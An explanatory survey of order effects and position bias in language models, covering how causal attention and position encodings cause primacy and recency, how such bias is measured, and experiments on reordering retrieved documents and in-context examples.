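# Order effects when language models read retrieved examples, and the use of forward and backward passes against position bias

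## How a language model reads a list, and how order effects are measured

An order effect is a change in a language model's output that comes only from rearranging its input. For example, a model might answer the same question differently when documents 2 and 4 swap places. When a model systematically gives an item more or less weight because of its position, researchers call this position bias. Primacy is extra weight on the earliest items and recency is extra weight on the latest; both terms come from research on human memory. Researchers first studied position bias in search engines and their users, as Li, Li and colleagues recount in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), and later found something similar in language models.

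Order matters most in systems that use retrieval. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. A retrieval system first searches a collection, such as a company's files, for the passages that best match the user's question, then gives them to the model along with the question. Each of these passages, or each worked example fetched in the same way, is a retrieved item. The order of the items usually depends more on the search software than on the question. Order can affect answers even when the input is short. *Stable-RAG* (2026) reports inconsistent answers after reordering five documents that totaled under a thousand tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text), even though the document containing the answer was always included.

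A system can put all the items into one prompt, which takes a single model call (one run of the model on one prompt), or present them one at a time, which takes roughly one call per item. In sequential reading, the model writes notes on item 1, then receives item 2 along with those notes, rewrites them, and continues through the list. Order matters because only the notes carry over between calls. What the model writes about item 3 depends on its notes from items 1 and 2, and it may drop that material when it rewrites the notes after reading item 9. When all the items are in a single prompt, order effects come from the model's internal workings.

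### Causal attention and position encodings

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these representations through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's representation, weighted by how well the tokens' contents match.

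Causal attention prevents each token from attending to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues used it in the part of their network that generates text, setting the scores for those connections to minus infinity before the scores are converted to weights. The model learns by predicting the next token, and it would learn nothing if it already had access to that token. Most of today's language models are built only from layers of this kind, according to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025).

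When the network reads three items in the order 1, 2, 3, it computes its representation of item 1 from that item and any instructions before it. Its representation of item 2 can also use item 1, and its representation of item 3 can use both earlier items. If item 1 is a story about "the new director" closing a factory, and the director's name appears only in item 3, the network processes the story without the name, and later text cannot change that representation. If item 3 comes first, the name is available when the network processes the story. A question at the end of the prompt can use all three items in either order, but their representations will differ depending on the order.

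Position encodings are the other source of order. Attention compares tokens by content, so without a mask or position encodings it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added position-dependent sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Many newer models use rotary encodings, which rotate a token's vector by an angle proportional to its position, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

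The causal mask gives a model information about token order even without position encodings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained causal models without encodings and found them competitive with standard ones. They conjecture that a model can infer a token's position from the number of tokens before it. This would not work without the mask, because attention with neither a mask nor encodings cannot take position into account, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, examined the other operations in a transformer and concluded that only causal attention and position encodings can produce position bias, so attempts to remove order from attention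 have to change both.

### Two meanings of "pass"

The terms "forward pass" and "backward pass" also have another meaning in neural networks. In a forward pass, the network computes its output from the input, layer by layer. In a backward pass, or backpropagation, the training software carries the error back through the layers to work out how to adjust the weights.

A forward reading pass takes the items in a list from first to last, and a backward reading pass takes them from last to first. A backward reading pass still consists of ordinary forward passes through the network and involves no training. It also keeps the order of the words within each item. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in their method, which discards the order between documents but keeps the order within each, because a model that lost the word order would have only an unordered collection of words.

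### Three measures

Write *q* for the question, *s₁ … s_K* for the *K* items, π for one particular order of them, and *f* for the model. The model is permutation invariant if

*f*(*q*, items in order π) = *f*(*q*, items in order π′) for every pair of orders π and π′.

*Set-LLM* (2025) uses this strict sense, in which the output is exactly the same whatever the input order. Li and colleagues require only that the total score over a dataset stay about the same across orders. A model could meet that weaker condition even if changing the order turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

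The position gap works on totals too. If Acc(π) is the model's accuracy when the items stand in order π, then

position gap = max Acc(π) − min Acc(π), over the orders tested, in percentage points.

The flip rate looks at single questions:

flip rate = (questions whose answer is not the same under all tested orders) ÷ (all questions).

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) defines this measure for two documents as the fraction of answers that change when the documents swap places.

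In an invented example that gives numbers for all three, a model answers ten questions twice, once with the items in forward order and once in backward order.

| Questions | Forward | Backward | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | no |
| 6 and 7 | right | wrong | yes |
| 8 | wrong | right | yes |
| 9 | wrong | wrong, but a different answer | yes |
| 10 | wrong | the same wrong answer | no |

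The changed answer to question 6 is enough to show that the model is not permutation invariant. Accuracy is 70% forwards and 60% backwards, a position gap of 10 points. Four of the ten answers changed, so the flip rate is 40%. The gap is much smaller than the flip rate because the gain on question 8 cancels one of the losses, and question 9 is wrong in both orders.

The gap can never exceed the flip rate. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) explains why in a study of multiple-choice options, and the same reasoning applies to documents. A question whose answer never changes is either right under every order or wrong under every order, so it cannot contribute to the gap. Question 10 illustrates why a low flip rate does not imply accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer under every order has a flip rate of zero.

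Both numbers also depend on how many orders the experimenters try. Three items have 6 possible orders and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, so studies test only a few, such as the reversal, a set of rotations, or several placements of the one item that matters. Adding an order to the test can raise the gap or the flip rate but never lower it, so a figure from two orders is not directly comparable with one from twenty.

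In real models, one of these measures can change greatly while another barely changes. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, put 1,140 multiple-choice questions to Llama-3.1-8B under every rotation of the options. The model's flip rate was 54.7% when it answered directly and 53.3% when it reasoned first, a difference that was not statistically significant. With reasoning, the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the right answer fell from 5.56 to 0.81. Reasoning therefore removed most of the position bias but left the order effect about the same. More than half the answers still depended on the arrangement, though no longer in a consistent direction.

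A correction can also improve one measure of order effects without improving another. Ok and colleagues compared two corrections across 41 models. One divides out a model's general bias toward certain option letters. The other presents each question's options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies the probabilities. Each roughly halved the spread of accuracy across positions, but only the reversal method reduced the flip rate. It did so by about a third, partly by making models choose the same wrong option consistently. The order effect that remains after a correction is the residual bias, and a fair account of it should include both the flip rate and the accuracy.

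Li and colleagues measured position gaps on English multiple-choice questions of 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, when the models answered directly and the prompt contained no examples. Adding five worked examples raised the small model's gap to 56.9 points, so the material around the items can evidently introduce its own bias.

### Why position matters at all

Causal attention favours early items because their influence accumulates across layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of every later token's context approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text's content. This happens because the first token influences later tokens both directly and through every token in between.

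In a simplified example with three items, each item is a single token that draws equally on itself and everything before it. After one layer, the last position, from which the model writes, holds a third of each item. After two layers, the shares of items 1, 2 and 3 are 61%, 28% and 11%, because the second layer mixes representations that already contain item 1. After three layers, the shares are about 79%, 18% and 4%.

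Real transformers counteract this with residual connections, which add each layer's result to the token's old representation instead of replacing it. If the old representation and the new mixture have equal weight, the two-layer shares become 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle item now has the least influence, which resembles the U-shaped accuracy curve found in experiments with long prompts. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift influence further towards the end, as Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues show in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026). Their model of these effects approximated the measured influence of tokens in ten trained networks with an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a version without residual connections.

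Chowdhury (2026) examined untrained networks in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. A 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights already showed the U-shape, and removing its rotary encodings barely changed the shape. On this account, the bias comes from the architecture, and training does not remove it.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) studied how training affects order effects. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights, using only memory tests of the kind psychologists use. Each test presented 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to produce the whole list in any order, so every position counted equally. In the running-span test, the model was cued to produce the last *n* nouns, with *n* drawn at random between 1 and 7, which rewards short-range retrieval and makes the final nouns count most. They trained some models on both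 tests together.

Training on running span produced recency, as expected from what the task rewarded. Training on free recall produced primacy, which is more surprising because the task favours no position. This primacy appeared mainly in where the models began recall. They got nearly the whole list right but strongly tended to start at its beginning. Joint training on both tasks made the GPT-2 models' accuracy U-shaped across list positions. Llama's accuracy stayed almost perfect throughout, and the only change was that it tended to start recall at either end of the list.

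To find where the primacy came from, Salvatore and colleagues tested two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads in one direction and carries a state from item to item, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets each item use information from the items before and after it, showed none and was about equally likely to start recalling from any position. This suggests that primacy depends on one-directional reading, though the two networks differ in many other ways. T5 also writes its output from left to right, so the contrast concerns how a model reads the list.

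The two explanations of the U-shape, that it exists before training and that it comes from training, are partly about different quantities. Chowdhury measured influence, meaning how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input token, as did Herasimchyk and colleagues, and both papers caution that this is not accuracy. Wu and colleagues, who did measure retrieval accuracy in small networks, saw the U only when the training data had put the answers at the first and last positions. Most likely, the architecture creates a position bias and training determines how much it affects the answers. Llama's nearly perfect recall fits this explanation better than it fits a bias that training can't change.

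### When order carries meaning

Not every order effect is a fault. Reversing the events of a story changes the story, so a model should not give the same summary of both versions. When Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) rearranged the sentences of school mathematics problems for *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, they left out problems where any rearrangement would change the meaning, such as those whose sentences follow a chain of events. For example, if Anna spends half her money and then earns ten dollars, swapping the two events changes how much she ends up with.

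The order of premises doesn't change what they prove, since "if A then B" and "if B then C" support the same conclusions either way round. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that models of the time were sensitive to it. On problems needing 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo produced a valid proof 96.5% of the time when the rules followed the order of the proof, 84% when they were reversed and 76% in one partly shuffled order. PaLM 2-L fell from 88% to 57.5%, and of the orders tested, it did worst with the reverse. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller effect in newer results, with reshuffling premises alone changing the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Order can still affect a model internally when its answers are stable. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes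 successful reasoning alongside internal representations that vary with the order.

The order of the steps in a finished proof matters because each step relies on earlier ones, but a model may not need that order for every task. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could still extract the final answer from completed chains of reasoning after their lines had been shuffled, and two large models lost no accuracy on a set of hard science questions. Extracting an answer that is already in the text is much easier than checking whether one step follows from another.

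In practice, the order of retrieved items carries information if a careful person would answer differently after the items were shuffled. Shuffling five encyclopaedia passages would not change that person's answer, but shuffling successive versions of a contract or the messages in a conversation might well change it, unless each item includes its own date and so the text itself contains the information that the order would have supplied.

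## One relevant document among twenty

The best-known test of position bias uses encyclopaedia passages, whose order ought not to affect the answer. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*, gave language models a question and a list of Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They moved that passage up and down the list and recorded how often the models answered correctly. (Salvatore and colleagues later reused the first half of the title for their memory experiments.)

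The 2,655 questions were searches that people had typed into Google, and human annotators had marked the answer to each in a Wikipedia paragraph. Each list held 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens. All but one were distractors, which look relevant to the question but do not answer it. Liu and colleagues took the distractors from a search system's best matches, leaving out any that contained the marked answer. This makes the test harder than hiding the passage among random text would, and the lists closer to what a retrieval system produces.

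Accuracy was highest when the answer was in the first or last passage and fell when it was in the middle. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop exceeded 20 percentage points. This model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages in the prompt and 88.3% with only the passage that contained the answer. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

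Liu and colleagues also tested whether the curve arose because models had learned that search results come in order of relevance, and so gave less weight to later ones. The U-shape remained when the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. When the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, every model's accuracy rose, but models still had trouble using the whole list. The curves were almost identical for the versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with 4,000-token and 16,000-token context windows (the maximum number of tokens that a model can take in at once). GPT-4, which the researchers ran on only 500 questions because of the cost, was more accurate but had the same U-shape. The smallest Llama 2 model was biased only towards the end of the list, while the two larger ones were biased towards both ends.

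With causal attention, a model processes the passages without the question when the question comes last. As a possible remedy, Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the passages. On the simpler task of looking up one entry in a list of 300 random codes, this raised the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6% in its worst position to a perfect score, but it barely changed the curve for documents. They also tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder processes each passage in the context of both earlier and later ones. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions on inputs within its training length, but the U-shape returned on longer inputs. Salvatore and colleagues also linked reading in both directions to less primacy in T5, but the Flan-UL2 results suggest that this benefit doesn't extend to inputs longer than those used in training.

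### The same test with newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in English, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Each list had 20 documents, with the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last (positions 0, 4, 9, 14 and 19 when counting from zero). They used 500 questions per language, so each model answered 2,500 prompts in each. These are the position gaps, in percentage points, for models answering without extended reasoning:

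| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
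| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Most of the curves were still U-shaped, but far shallower than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model does have by far the largest average gap, but the trend is weak among the rest. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and Qwen3-8B has 8 billion, yet their average gaps are the same. Gaps were smallest in English, averaging 3.1 points, and largest in Arabic and Spanish, at 4.6. Arabic had the largest gap for Qwen3-235B and both DeepSeek models, but the smallest for GPT-5.2.

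The smallest gaps in the table could be mostly noise. Suppose a model has no position bias, but moving the document from any position to another randomly changes whether one answer in ten is right. With 500 questions, its accuracy at each position would vary by about one point by chance, and the gap between the best and worst of five positions would average about 2.3 points. GPT-5.2's English gap of 2.1 points is therefore compatible with no position bias. With 2,655 questions, the same assumptions give an average gap of about one point, so chance cannot explain the drop of more than 20 points in 2023.

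Better models are probably not the only reason the gaps shrank. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, whereas the main 2023 experiment used the search system's closest matches. A random document is usually easy to rule out because it's about something else. The dataset also changed, so we can't tell from these two experiments how much of the improvement came from the models.

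Thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, had even flatter curves. When Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with thinking on and off, accuracy varied less across positions with it on. They also examined the 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with thinking on. In 38.4% of these cases, the non-thinking version had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had not cited the most relevant document. The remaining cases had no clear explanation.

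Causal attention may explain the improvement. The reasoning comes after the whole list, so every token of it can draw on every document, and the model can restate the passages that matter just before it answers. That would work somewhat like a second reading, though the experiment did not test this. A longer chain of reasoning also takes more computation and delays the answer. Even when the curve is flat, individual answers can change with the order, as in Hanna and Feng's multiple-choice experiment, and Li and colleagues do not report flip rates.

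### How full the context window is

Some studies of very long inputs found no U-shape at all. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, attribute much of this disagreement to how full the context window was. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The relevant text stood at the beginning, middle or end, and irrelevant text padded the input until it filled between 6% and 100% of the window. They measured

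primacy = Acc(first) − Acc(middle)

recency = Acc(last) − Acc(middle)

and defined the strength of the U-shape as the sum of the two when both are positive, and zero otherwise.

The U-shape was strongest when the input filled up to half of the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for relevant text at the beginning fell to the level for text in the middle or below it, while accuracy for text at the end stayed fairly stable. With a full window, models generally did better the closer the relevant text was to the end. Veseli and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced their synthetic texts with Wikipedia pages and asked 100 factual questions that models could not answer from memory. Earlier experiments that found the U-shape mostly used inputs of under 6,000 tokens, whereas a study that did not find it used about 100,000.

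They also paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about a fact it depended on. For example, a model that had to infer whether Samantha is younger than Julian also had to report whether Samantha is younger than Julie, which the text stated directly. Llama-3.1-70B got 76% of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the simpler question correctly, and 42% when it had not. When the model had found the fact, its accuracy depended much less on position. Most of the bias therefore seems to arise while the model is finding the relevant text, before it reasons about it.

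Twenty passages of 100 tokens fill less than 2% of a 128,000-token window, below the smallest share that Veseli and colleagues tested. A list this short is more likely to produce a U-shape than a steady preference for the end, if it produces any bias. The preference for the end matters more for prompts that hold whole books or hundreds of documents, although a system can avoid filling the window by reading the text in chunks.

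*Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (Hutter, Rau and colleagues, 2025) compared four models using three types of distractor and found that the pattern of position bias differed between models, even on short lists. A rule such as "put the best document first" may therefore suit one model and not another.

### Distracting passages in real search results

In the experiments of Liu and Li, every list contains exactly one document chosen for its answer. A real search may return several such documents or none, along with some that are actively misleading. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, argue that under these conditions position bias largely cancels out. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering questions with retrieved documents.)

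To measure how misleading a passage is, they gave a model the question and that passage alone, and told it to abstain if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect of an irrelevant passage *p* on question *q* is

DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(model abstains, given *q* and *p*).

A passage with a score above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor, and one below 0.2 as a weak one.

With one relevant passage among four weak distractors, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B formed a shallow U. It was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, more than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst positions. A hard distractor was also more distracting at either end of the list, where the distracting effect of the whole list was 36–44%, compared with 28–34% when the hard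 distractor was nearer the middle.

Search systems rank passages by apparent relevance, so they put many hard distractors near the top. With search based on learned representations of meaning, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages, and better search systems returned more of them than a simple keyword search did. Moving the top-ranked passages into favoured positions therefore promotes the most misleading passages along with the right answer.

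Cuconasu and colleagues then arranged real search results in five ways, using 1,500 questions and either five or ten passages. The first three were the search system's ranking, its reverse, and a random order. The fourth put the top-ranked passages where the model had been most accurate in the controlled test, and the fifth kept them out of the positions where distractors had done the most harm. Only the accuracy-based arrangement differed significantly from random order, and only in one case, with ten passages from one search system. With so many comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

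These significance tests compared each arrangement only with random order. In the published scores, reversing the ranking, which puts the top passage next to the question, scored higher than the original ranking in 12 of the 14 combinations of model, search system and list length, by about one point on average. These two orders are the closest to a forward and a backward reading pass. The combinations share the same questions, so they are not independent evidence, but the consistent direction suggests a small advantage for the reverse order that the tests were too weak to detect.

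Memorised answers may also have hidden some of the effect of position. Llama 3.3 70B answered about 72% of the questions on these benchmarks without any passages and about 74% with the top five. When the passages add so little, their order cannot matter much on average. Qwen 2.5 7B relied on them far more, answering about 45% without passages and about 71% with them in random order. Cuconasu and colleagues found it the most sensitive to position of the four models they tested.

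*Rank4Gen* (2026) appears to contradict the claim that order hardly matters in practice. It retrieved five candidate documents per question, identified the relevant ones and tried every order of them. Performance varied substantially with the order, even when every document in the prompt was relevant, which agrees with the results in *Stable-RAG*.

The results are compatible if the best order differs between questions. Cuconasu and colleagues compared fixed ordering rules by average accuracy, where gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Their argument about distractors explains why no simple rule improves accuracy much, but it doesn't show how often the order changes an individual answer. If that happens often, having the model read the same list in more than one order could still show which answers are unreliable.

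*Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) tried to reproduce these position effects with current models. By drawing repeated subsets of questions, it found that small sets can hide or exaggerate order effects. It also re-examined a recent industry study of retrieval and traced discrepancies with that study's results to choices such as using too few questions and having language models grade the answers. When a search system selected the documents, the effects of order and list length depended strongly on the quality of the search and on the model. The paper concludes that results from idealised tests do not always carry over to real systems, which supports part of the argument about distractors. But since the order effect varies with the model and the search system, it can't be assumed to be negligible in every case. The advantage of reversed order reported above is small, so confirming it would require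 a large set of questions.

### Reordering before a single reading

If a model favours certain positions, a system can put the best documents there, and the model still reads the list only once. Liu and colleagues suggested moving relevant passages towards the start of the prompt. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes AttnRank, which chooses the positions by measuring where a particular model directs its attention.

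In a one-time calibration step, AttnRank runs the model on about 400 sample prompts and measures how much attention the question's tokens give to each document position. It uses the first attention layer, where position influences attention most relative to content, and averages the measurements into a profile for the model. For each new question, it puts the top-ranked search result in the position that receives the most attention, the second result in the position that receives the next most, and so on.

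For example, suppose the model attends most to position 5, followed by positions 1, 4, 2 and 3. The system puts the top-ranked document in position 5, the second in position 1, the third in position 4, the fourth in position 2 and the fifth in position 3, so the model reads them in the order 2, 4, 5, 3, 1. Rearranging the list takes almost no computation, and the system can reuse the profile for every later question. But calibration requires access to the model's attention weights, so it can't be used with models whose providers don't expose them.

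Yi and colleagues tested ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and all ten attended more to documents at both ends of the list than to those in the middle. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together. The models evidently respond to a document's place in the list, not just to a token's distance from the edge of the prompt.

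They tested AttnRank with five retrieved documents on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. They also tested it with Code Llama on MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues for which a search step retrieves worked examples. The table shows average accuracy, in percent:

| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 | 45.62 |
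| Best first | 42.63 | 32.85 | 46.36 |
| Best last | 43.55 | 34.50 | 46.92 |
| Best at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 | 46.79 |
| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 | 47.20 |

AttnRank gained about two points over random order on the question sets and 1.6 on the dialogues. Putting the best document last needs no calibration and achieved much of the same gain, coming within 1.2 points of AttnRank on HotpotQA and within 0.3 on the other two datasets. Across the ten models and two question sets, AttnRank beat this rule 15 times, tied once and lost four times. For InternLM3-8B, putting the best document first worked better than either method.

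Cuconasu and colleagues had tried almost the same idea, placing top-ranked passages where the model was most accurate, and found almost no gain over random order. Differences in the tasks may explain this. AttnRank's questions needed several documents, and its search system was among the best available for such questions, so the top-ranked documents were probably more often useful and less often misleading. Cuconasu and colleagues used questions that a single passage can answer and left multi-document questions for future work. In both experiments, putting the best document last gave a small advantage, and this order is easy to try.

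No reordering method can do better than the ranking it starts from. *Found in the Middle* (2024) makes this point about several such methods and reports further gains from also correcting the model's attention for position. Tasks that need every item pose a different problem, because moving one item into a favoured position pushes another out.

Attention Sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer introduced in 2023, does not depend on the search system's ranking but needs extra readings. The model reads the documents and begins to answer, and the method records how much attention each document receives. It then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and the model reads the list again. This can repeat several times.

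Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, report an experiment that tested whether correcting the attention scores for position could replace the repeated readings. An automated research system designed and ran it. Each prompt contained about 28,000 tokens, with one relevant document among roughly 166. Both models were variants of Llama 2 with extended context windows, and their accuracy over 600 questions was as follows:

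| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort, corrected for position | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds of sorting | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For LLaMA-2-7B-32K, a single sort moved the relevant document almost to the end of the list, so later rounds could improve little. YaRN-Llama-2-7B had a much stronger bias towards recent text, which distorted the attention scores used for sorting. Correcting the scores recovered only 37% of the difference between one round and five, even though the correction was tuned on the test questions. The correction therefore could not replace the other four rounds for this model, although each round repeats both the sorting and the answer. The models are old and the test is synthetic, and newer models with smaller position gaps have less to gain from either method.

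## Tasks in which every example counts

Moving one decisive document to a favoured position doesn't help when every item matters. Researchers have studied two such tasks. In one, the items are worked examples that show a model how to do a task. In the other, the model decides which of two labels is more common in a long list.

### Worked examples in a prompt

A prompt for sorting film reviews might contain four labelled reviews, two positive and two negative, followed by a new, unlabelled review. The model works out the task from the examples and labels the new review, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. None of the four examples contains the answer, and their order carries no information.

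In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples in a prompt on models from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy, close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy varied little with order on film reviews, but it still varied widely when the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Adding examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders.

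No order worked for every model. An order that gave GPT-2 XL 88.7% accuracy gave the next smaller GPT-2 model 51.6%. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.05.

Recency accounts for part of this. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, moved the smaller GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% just by reordering four examples. They also counted how often it gave each label. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, it strongly favoured "negative". After three positive examples and one negative, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the last example outweighed the other three. On factual questions, it repeated the answers from the third and fourth examples too often, by 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points, compared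 with 8.5 and 8.3 for the first and second. (*Order Matters* (2025) describes this study as finding too much reliance on early examples, but these measurements show the opposite.)

Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the new review with a meaningless input, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They corrected the bias by dividing each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input. Suppose a review scores 55% positive and 45% negative. The corrected scores are 0.55 ÷ 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 ÷ 0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the answer changes to negative.

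Their version used three meaningless inputs, which took three extra model calls. A system can reuse the result for every later review as long as the examples and their order stay the same, but one that retrieves new examples for each question would need the extra calls every time. The correction also leaves much of the order effect in place. When Lu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL, accuracy was much higher but still varied widely with the order of the examples.

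### Searching for a good order

Lu and colleagues noticed that most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label, so they looked for orders that spread the labels more evenly. The model first generates its own test inputs by continuing the prompts. The method then scores each order by the entropy of the labels it produces:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the share of test inputs that receive label *v*. If an order makes the model label everything positive, *H* is 0. If the labels split evenly between two options, *H* is 0.69, the maximum. For GPT-2 XL, choosing high-scoring orders raised accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for an ideal choice.

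This method needs no labelled test data, but it assumes that the real inputs are fairly balanced. If nine reviews in ten were positive, an even split would be a sign of error. It also needs much more computation as the list grows, since five examples have 120 possible orders and eight have 40,320.

Some positions may matter more than others, which would shorten the search. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (Nguyen and Wong, 2023) measured how much individual examples changed the accuracy of the model OPT-6.7B at each of four positions. Examples had steadily more influence the closer they were to the end of the list. *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared the final internal representations, from which a model predicts its answer, across all 120 orders of five examples. Orders that shared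 their first or last example tended to produce similar representations, and the first example usually had the stronger effect.

Pham and colleagues attribute the effect of the first example partly to causal attention, which fits the way early influence accumulates across layers. The first example's strong influence on the representation doesn't rule out recency bias in the answers, because similar representations do not show which label the model favours. If orders with the same first and last examples are interchangeable, a search over five examples needs 20 trials instead of 120. Their search method uses this pattern and cut running time by at least 92% compared with an exhaustive search, with comparable accuracy.

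Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) report gains of 5.5 to 10.5 percentage points with *OptiSeq*, which chooses the order of examples at run time using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own outputs. Such a method suits retrieval better than a search over one fixed set of examples, but it adds computation to every question.

### How a model offsets its own recency bias

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three small models use labelled examples. They studied the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have not been trained to follow instructions. A typical prompt contained twelve short sentences, each followed by one of two labels. Many labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models could not rely on what the labels meant.

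Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and weight the earlier tokens differently. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy information about each sentence into the representation of the label that follows it. If the label "foo" follows a complaint, for instance, its representation then includes the information that the sentence was a complaint. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare it with this stored information and copy the labels that match.

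The reader heads give extra weight to late examples. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first example to the last, which gives the last example about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of an equally good match at the start. In Qwen3-4B, another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, reduce the score of whichever label appeared most recently.

Gao and Gao disabled the brakes by replacing their outputs with average values, then measured the change in the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Disabling the brakes nearly tripled the average margin but made the model favour the last label in the list. Disabling 24 random heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. The brakes therefore offset the recency bias but also somewhat reduce the model's confidence in the right answer.

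With the brakes working, rearranging the twelve examples left the average margin unchanged. But on half of the prompts, it moved the margin by more than one unit, which changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of at least 2.7. Such a shift could lower the probability of the correct label from 60% to 36%. The average margin in Qwen3-4B was only about 0.7, so many of these shifts were large enough to change an answer.

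Hanna and Feng found the same contrast in their multiple-choice experiment, where reasoning removed most of the consistent bias but not the changes in individual answers. The unchanged average is also taken over many prompts with different examples, so a developer who uses one fixed set may still find that some orders work better than others, as Lu and colleagues did.

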